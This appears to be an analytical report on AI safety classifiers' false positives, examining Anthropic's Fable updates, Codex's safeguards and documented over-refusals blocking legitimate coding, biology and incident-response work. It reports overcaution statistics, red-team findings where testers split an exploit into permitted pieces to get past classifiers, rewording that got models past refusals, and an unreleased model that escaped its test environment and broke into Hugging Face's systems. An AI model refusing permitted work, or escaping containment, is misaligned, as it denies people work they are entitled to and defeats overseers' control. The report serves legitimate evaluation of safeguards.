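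These reports can't establish that the words were the cause, because low-level code differs from other code in many other ways. Someone could test this by running the same file twice, once with "hook" renamed throughout.

### The biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Because Anthropic changed the classifier and not just its threshold, the reduction in fallbacks did not necessarily let more harmful requests through.

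The benefit went mainly to students, patients and clinicians. Fable 5 still passed dual-use requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Flagged biology requests now went to the newer Opus 5, so the remaining fallbacks probably did less harm than before. The 85% figure doesn't include that improvement.

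Less than a month later, Anthropic described the same update differently. It said the safeguards fired 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". That isn't the same claim. Suppose the original classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, of which 600 were for benign elementary or medical questions and 400 were for research:

| Meaning of "85% less" | Fallbacks left | Overall fall |
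|---|---|---|
| All biology fallbacks (August wording) | 150 | 85% |
| Only benign elementary and medical ones (September wording) | 490 | 51% |

Both statements could be true if almost all the original fallbacks were for elementary questions, which is plausible given how much the first classifier blocked. But then the figure would apply only to elementary questions, not to biology as a whole.

Outsiders could check the claim cheaply by repeating the MMLU test. If the 85% reduction applied to the MMLU questions, the 43 blocks would fall to six or seven.

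Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate for the old or new version.

### Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. In its announcement, Anthropic says the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". It also says that Claude Code users can expect an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two percentages would match only if wrongful and correct blocks fell at the same rate, or if nearly all the blocks were wrongful.

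Part of the fall came from a change in policy. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, where it thinks the work more often helps attackers. Suppose there used to be 100 interventions, 40 of them for vulnerability finding that the policy now allows. If a better classifier cut the other 60 to 40, the total would fall by 60%, but two-thirds of that drop would come from the new policy. Users benefit from both changes, but treating the whole 60% as a gain in accuracy would overestimate how much the classifier improved.

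The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's "previous safeguards" may mean the July classifier, which had increased false positives on coding. If, for example, that classifier raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% fall would bring them to 60, only 40% below the level at launch.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has better evidence. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how much of this work the safeguards on Fable 5.1 and other models would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly less than Fable 5's but more than those on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is much closer to a false positive rate than a count of interventions is, because it measures blocking as a share of benign work and applies different safeguards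 to the same kind of traffic. Its weakness is that the language model could misjudge sessions, counting an attacker who poses as a defender as benign or excluding a defender whose work looks aggressive.

The card also tests the model's own refusals, on harmful and benign requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Here both rates are available:

| Model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
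|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, API without a system prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, API without a system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |

On Claude.ai, over-refusal fell by about two-fifths with almost no change in safety. On the API, Fable 5 already had hardly any over-refusal, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%. Anthropic notes that it grades these responses conservatively, and that many of the harmful ones discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

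Anthropic ran the tests behind the 0.34% figure without the production classifiers, which caused most of the complaints, so the figure does not show what share of benign requests Fable 5.1 blocks.

Benchmark scores roughly measure the work lost to safeguards, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards therefore seem to have reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth, even though Opus models took over when a classifier intervened. Some of the gap may be noise, and some of the lost tasks may involve work that the policy forbids.

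Comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 is less informative. The score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, rose from 17.1% to 31.4%. However, Fable 5 got zero on every task in which a safeguard intervened, while any flagged tasks in Fable 5.1's run went to an Opus model. Part of the increase may therefore come from how Anthropic scored blocked tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes them may soon be out of date.

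### Did the protection hold?

Of all the updates, Fable 5.1 came with the most detailed evidence on this point. Its classifiers flagged essentially everything in Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity examples. An automated attacker, allowed 400 calls per attempt and able to go back and try again after a block, found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5. Three outside organisations also tested it:

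- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones. It also failed to produce a working exploit in 24 scenarios involving code with known flaws.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but reported 11 possible breaks.

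Those 11 sessions show the limits of blocking individual requests. One was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into pieces that the policy allows, such as a bug fix with its test or an explanation of a type of flaw, without telling Fable 5.1 their overall aim. Four of these sessions led to an exploit, and each time a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

A classifier could stop this by refusing bug fixes and explanations, but that would hurt a great many programmers for little gain, especially since Anthropic expects weaker models to get similar results without help. Looking for patterns across many requests seems better.

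This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic reduced wrongful cybersecurity blocks without an obvious loss of protection. It doesn't apply to the biology update, which used a different classifier and concerned a different kind of harm.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks fell by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1 in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

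If all the blocks concerned either cybersecurity or biology, the overall fall of 55% implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic didn't state this share, and it is approximate because the percentages are rounded. It suggests that programmers and security staff had become the main people affected.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, so the smaller number of blocks does little to help penetration testers or virologists without access to Mythos.

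### Why the percentages can't be multiplied

It is tempting to combine the two 60% cuts in cybersecurity blocks. If 40% remained after September and 40% of those remained after November, only 16% would be left, a fall of 84% since launch. The published figures don't support this:

| Update | Reported effect on users | Unit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback | None |
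| 1 July | More benign requests flagged | No figure | Earlier Fable 5 classifier |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks | Earlier biology classifier |
| 1 September | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Previous Fable 5 safeguards |
| 9 November | About 55% fewer | Blocks in three products | Fable 5.1 |

The September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figure also includes two other products. More security staff may also have brought their work to Fable 5.1 once it allowed vulnerability finding, and some of that work would have triggered the remaining blocks.

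Blocks may also have fallen because frustrated users left. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

The later percentages also can't be applied to the original 5%, because the number of interventions and the share of sessions affected may not fall by the same percentage. Suppose 100 sessions each contain ten interventions. If an update reduces this to four per session, interventions fall by 60%, but all 100 sessions are still affected. If the update instead removes every intervention from 60 sessions and leaves the other 40 unchanged, both measures fall by 60%.

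### Paying for a blocked request

Some wrongful blocks also cost API customers money, because Anthropic charges for interrupted answers and for some refusals that arrive before any output.

The cost of a blocked request depends heavily on the length of the conversation. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 200,000 tokens of context would cost $2 before any discount for stored text. At Fable 5.2's price of $8, it would cost $1.60. With Fable 5.1, the discount would bring the cost down to about 15 cents if the system had already processed and stored 190,000 of those tokens. Trying again on another model costs extra, and an agent that retries automatically may run up several charges before anyone notices.

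The charge for refused requests is meant to deter probing, but honest customers will care about the price and attackers with stolen payment details may not. Anthropic could refund the charge when its reviewers later judge a refused request benign, and publish the number of such cases.

### The figures that would complete the picture

Anthropic has probably made Fable much less frustrating since June. To show by how much, and at what cost in security, it would need to publish:

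- the share of benign requests blocked in each subject, before and after each update, based on reviewed samples
- the share of attacks missed by the same versions at the same thresholds, including the old and new biology classifiers
- the increase in false positives caused by the July classifier
- how much of September's 60% came from allowing vulnerability finding
- how many accounts the blocks affected, and what share of the blocks fell on the worst-affected 1%

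Anthropic planned to delete Fable traffic after 30 days in almost all cases, so it probably can't replay June's requests now. It could run the old safeguards on current traffic without acting on their results, and have people review the requests on which the old and current safeguards disagree. Testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards this way would also require running the requests through Fable 5.1 itself, because those safeguards begin with a probe.

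## Other documented cases of legitimate work blocked

Anthropic published figures with most of its changes to Fable 5's safeguards. For other cases, the evidence is mostly complaints, news reports and occasional admissions by developers. It often shows what went wrong, but rarely how many people were affected.

### Llama 2 and Claude 2.1

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its default system prompt told the model to be cautious, and users soon complained that it refused harmless technical questions. The model refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts, which confirmed the problem but doesn't measure how often it refused ordinary requests.

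In August 2023 Meta recommended leaving out Llama 2's default system prompt to reduce false refusals, which anyone running the model could do immediately. The later Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts.

Users of Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, posted similar examples, including a refusal to explain how to kill Python processes. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones were much less likely to refuse borderline requests.

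In both cases the model itself was refusing, whereas many of the 2026 complaints concern separate classifiers.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with safeguards that automatically blocked some cybersecurity requests. Complaints on Claude Code's public issue tracker rose to more than 30 that month, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises a report by The Register. Users said the safeguards flagged ordinary software development, computational structural biology and teaching material about cybersecurity.

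In *Claude opus 4.7*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes blocks on seemingly trivial requests, such as changing a value from true to false and making "Hello, world!" edits. Something other than the edits probably triggered the blocks. Coding tools usually send the model project files and standing instructions along with the request, and the classifier may have reacted to something in those. Repeating the edit in an empty project, then adding the files back a few at a time, would help find the cause.

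Thirty complaints can't be converted into a rate of wrongful blocks without knowing how many people used the model and what share of wrongly blocked users opened an issue. If one in 100 did, about 3,000 people were affected, but if only one in 10,000 did, the number was about 300,000. Some people may also have complained more than once, and a public issue rarely contains enough of the conversation for others to confirm that the request was benign.

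The rise is also hard to interpret because complaints would increase if Claude Code gained users, if the new model attracted more security work, or if news coverage encouraged people to post. Comparing complaints about refusals with other complaints on the same tracker would help a little, since having more users should increase both.

RefusalBench provides better evidence, though only for one field. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the benchmark's benign protein-design prompts as Opus 4.6 did. This result makes the structural biologists' complaints much more believable, but has little bearing on the trivial code edits.

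Anthropic seems to have fixed some of the problems. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers Opus 4.7 a substantial improvement overall but mentions strange refusals, "not all of which are solved". He likes the model and uses it for his own coding, so his criticism probably doesn't just reflect a general dislike of Anthropic's safeguards.

### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI tightened the safeguards on its coding agent, Codex, when it launched the model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and began using classifiers to detect suspicious cybersecurity activity. Its announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), warned that these changes might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". It also acknowledged that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it.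 The announcement introduced Trusted Access, the verification programme that OpenAI now calls Daybreak.

Codex sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, at first without telling everyone affected. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber reports that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response. A follow-up comment reports that the problem returned after identity verification.

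The log is good evidence that another model answered, though it can't establish that a cybersecurity flag caused the switch or that the flagged request was benign. But OpenAI evidently knew that some users were being switched without notice. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes what appears to be a company statement promising notifications throughout Codex.

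*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sent.

OpenAI has since given some users waiting for one of GPT-5.6's additional safety checks the option to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI says this option won't make Codex switch models silently. Users can take the quicker answer for a simple question and still wait for the better model when debugging a difficult fault.

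Users continued to report false positives. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten substantial complaints on Codex's issue tracker between April and July. The blocked work includes routine system administration, maintenance of local code and authorised defensive work. These complaints justify an investigation, but they have the same limits as those about Opus 4.7.

Some users complain of a more serious harm, flags that apply to their whole account. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, reports that these flags carried over into unrelated sessions and that logging out didn't clear them. Some affected users also had trouble completing the Trusted Access verification that was supposed to help them. If that is right, the users with the most false positives may be underrepresented among verified users, and a study of verified users would underestimate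 the problem.

Vaughan attributes many flags to words such as "token" and "secrets", and suggests stating in a project file that the work is defensive. The explanation would be easy to test by changing only the suspected word. The advice may not work, since Campbell and colleagues found that three models from 2024 refused more often when defenders stated their purpose or permission. Codex's classifiers may behave differently, so the advice still needs testing on Codex.

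Some blocks on defenders may be deliberate policy rather than classifier mistakes. In OpenAI's own example of the benefits of Trusted Access, a user asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability in React, a software library for building websites, to check that a fix works. OpenAI describes this as a defensive task, but GPT-5.5 with default access flags it. OpenAI may well intend to reserve such requests for verified users, in which case a defender who objects is disagreeing with the policy rather than reporting a false positive.

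OpenAI says it expects the cybersecurity checks on its API to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but gives no figure. Users who lose access can ask support to restore it before the seven-day restriction ends. Even an exact figure for the API wouldn't show how often Codex blocks legitimate work, because Codex has different safeguards.

### The faulty update to Codex's reviewer

Codex also has an automatic reviewer, Guardian, which approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. According to Vaughan, an update to Guardian's instructions on 9 July 2026 made it treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Guardian also blocked publishing software packages and routine replacement of passwords and keys.

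OpenAI restored the previous version on 13 July. The release note Vaughan quotes mentions a "prompting regression", meaning a change to the reviewer's instructions had made it worse. The note is good evidence that the update was faulty, but Vaughan is the only source for what Guardian blocked, and he doesn't say how many actions were blocked or how many users were affected.

Programmers upload code constantly, so if this fault was as widespread as Vaughan describes, running the new reviewer on a few thousand recorded actions should have revealed it. OpenAI could then have fixed the instructions before any user lost work. Vaughan is right that no test suite can guarantee that a new prompt will improve this kind of reviewer, but OpenAI didn't need a guarantee to catch this fault.

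### Reverse engineering with Codex and Claude Code

In autumn 2026, hobbyists were using a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything to have Codex or Claude Code reverse-engineer the software in their own devices. They studied 3D printers, removed advertising from smart TVs and revived gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. In November, Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that AI companies were cracking down on this work.

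VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on Koebler's report, says Claude Code has refused users' requests to decompile programs, which means turning them back into something like readable code. Some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts. One user, who had been working on Samsung TVs, denied ever looking for vulnerabilities and said the ban cost about $500.

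On 26 October an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. This is stronger evidence than the complaints, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to invent a fault in its own product. But "mostly" means some blocks may have been correct, and it isn't clear whether Gogineni was also referring to the account bans. VPNLab reports that by 10 November OpenAI had not said how many accounts were affected or whether it would restore them.

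Claude Code's behaviour is harder to classify. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no official ban on reverse engineering at either company. However, Claude Code reruns flagged cybersecurity requests on Opus 4.8 if the user sent them to a Fable model or Opus 5.5.

Anthropic does have policies that overlap with the hobbyists' work. It didn't allow Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which are what people decompile to study their TVs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* describes another restriction and users' reports that Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering. A refusal to decompile a program might therefore enforce a policy if the program is a game but be a false positive if it is a printer's software, so a reviewer would need to know what the program was and what the user wanted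 from it.

It is also unclear whether either company tightened its classifiers just before the complaints began. The new tool may instead have sent the classifiers much more of an unusual kind of benign work that they already handled badly. The number of people affected could then have risen sharply while the false positive rate for reverse engineering stayed the same.

Some researchers are moving to models they can run themselves. Matt Brown, a penetration tester quoted by VPNLab, is buying hardware to do this because he thinks the large companies' rules change without warning. He has already used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find a gas monitor's hidden Bluetooth commands. A device owner without his skills or a powerful computer would have more trouble doing the same.

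### Incident responders and security vendors

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the clearest reported case of safeguards interfering with urgent work. An unreleased OpenAI model was being tested without its usual safeguards when it escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's responders had 17,600 intrusion logs to investigate. Claude Opus and Fable largely refused to analyse the attacker's commands, exploit code and traces of its control servers.

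Hugging Face's engineers wrote that the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". They moved the work to GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Anthropic lists log analysis and reverse engineering of malware as benign uses, so at least some of the refusals seem to have been wrongful under its policy. The account is fairly reliable because the engineers were describing their own incident, but "largely refused" doesn't give a refusal rate, and neither TechTarget nor Bianco says how many hours the switch took.

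Bianco's article for Cisco Talos bases its argument on this same break-in and doesn't report refusals during Talos's own investigations, so it doesn't add a second incident to the evidence. Bianco does make the useful point that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital's security team might have had to analyse the logs by hand.

ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, told TechTarget about a small test. Its engineers asked AI agents to investigate whether attackers were exploiting a known Windows vulnerability, and many models refused when the request named the vulnerability. When the engineers described the suspicious network behaviour instead and broke the work into steps, most models completed it, but one major model refused every version.

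This resembles a minimal pair, except that the engineers changed both the wording and the structure of the task. Testing each change separately would show whether the vulnerability's name caused the block. ExtraHop's account also omits the number of models and attempts, so it is mainly useful as an idea for a proper test.

Vendors have started designing products that don't depend on one model. In July, 15 of them founded the Agentic SOC Alliance, named after security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation for attacks. It proposes keeping security data and controls separate from the AI model, so that a customer can replace a model that refuses a task.

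Vendors would have reason to use several models even if none ever refused, so their move to several models isn't a good measure of harm from refusals. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that different models often found different ones.

Most of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Cisco, ExtraHop and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Hugging Face benefits when companies use open-weight models. Their examples may be accurate, but these companies have little reason to publicise incidents in which a closed model helped without trouble. An independent study would select incidents before knowing whether the models had refused.

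Attackers can also provoke refusals on purpose to hinder defenders.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Best evidence | Before-and-after measurement | Test most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38% of XSTest's safe prompts refused | Comparison with a later model | Paired test set |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic's acknowledgement | Anthropic's comparison with Claude 3 | Paired test set |
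| Claude Opus 4.7 | RefusalBench | Yes, for protein design | Paired set for biology, replay for coding |
| Codex rerouting | A user's log | None | Shadow deployment |
| Codex's reviewer | OpenAI's release note | None | Replay of recorded actions |
| Reverse engineering | An OpenAI engineer's admission | None | Paired test set, then monitoring by topic |
| Hugging Face's investigation | The engineers' own account | None | Whole tasks from simulated incidents |

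Among the 2026 cases, the best comparison is for Opus 4.7, because RefusalBench gave it and its predecessor the same benign prompts. But most of the complaints came from programmers, and there is no such comparison for their work. Anthropic could have made one by replaying consenting users' Claude Code sessions, including the project files, through the new classifier and reviewing the requests that only the new one flagged.

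OpenAI expected some false positives when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Before the launch, it could have calibrated the classifiers on the previous model's traffic in shadow mode, where they flag requests without acting on them. This wouldn't have exposed every mistake, since people use a more capable model differently, but it would have left less calibration to do after launch, when mistakes affected users. Checking the model name in the response would also have caught rerouting without a notice.

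Replaying earlier traffic is less useful for the reverse-engineering case, because that traffic would have contained little work with a tool that had only just become popular. The team could have tested the classifier before release on paired examples that contrasted repairing one's own device with breaking into someone else's. After release, counting flags by topic could have alerted the team before users started losing accounts.

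Incident response needs its own test because it is too rare to make up much of any ordinary sample. A developer could give the complete system the logs and malware from an old, resolved attack and ask it to work out what happened. Running the investigation with and without the safeguards would measure how much of the work they blocked and how much time they added.
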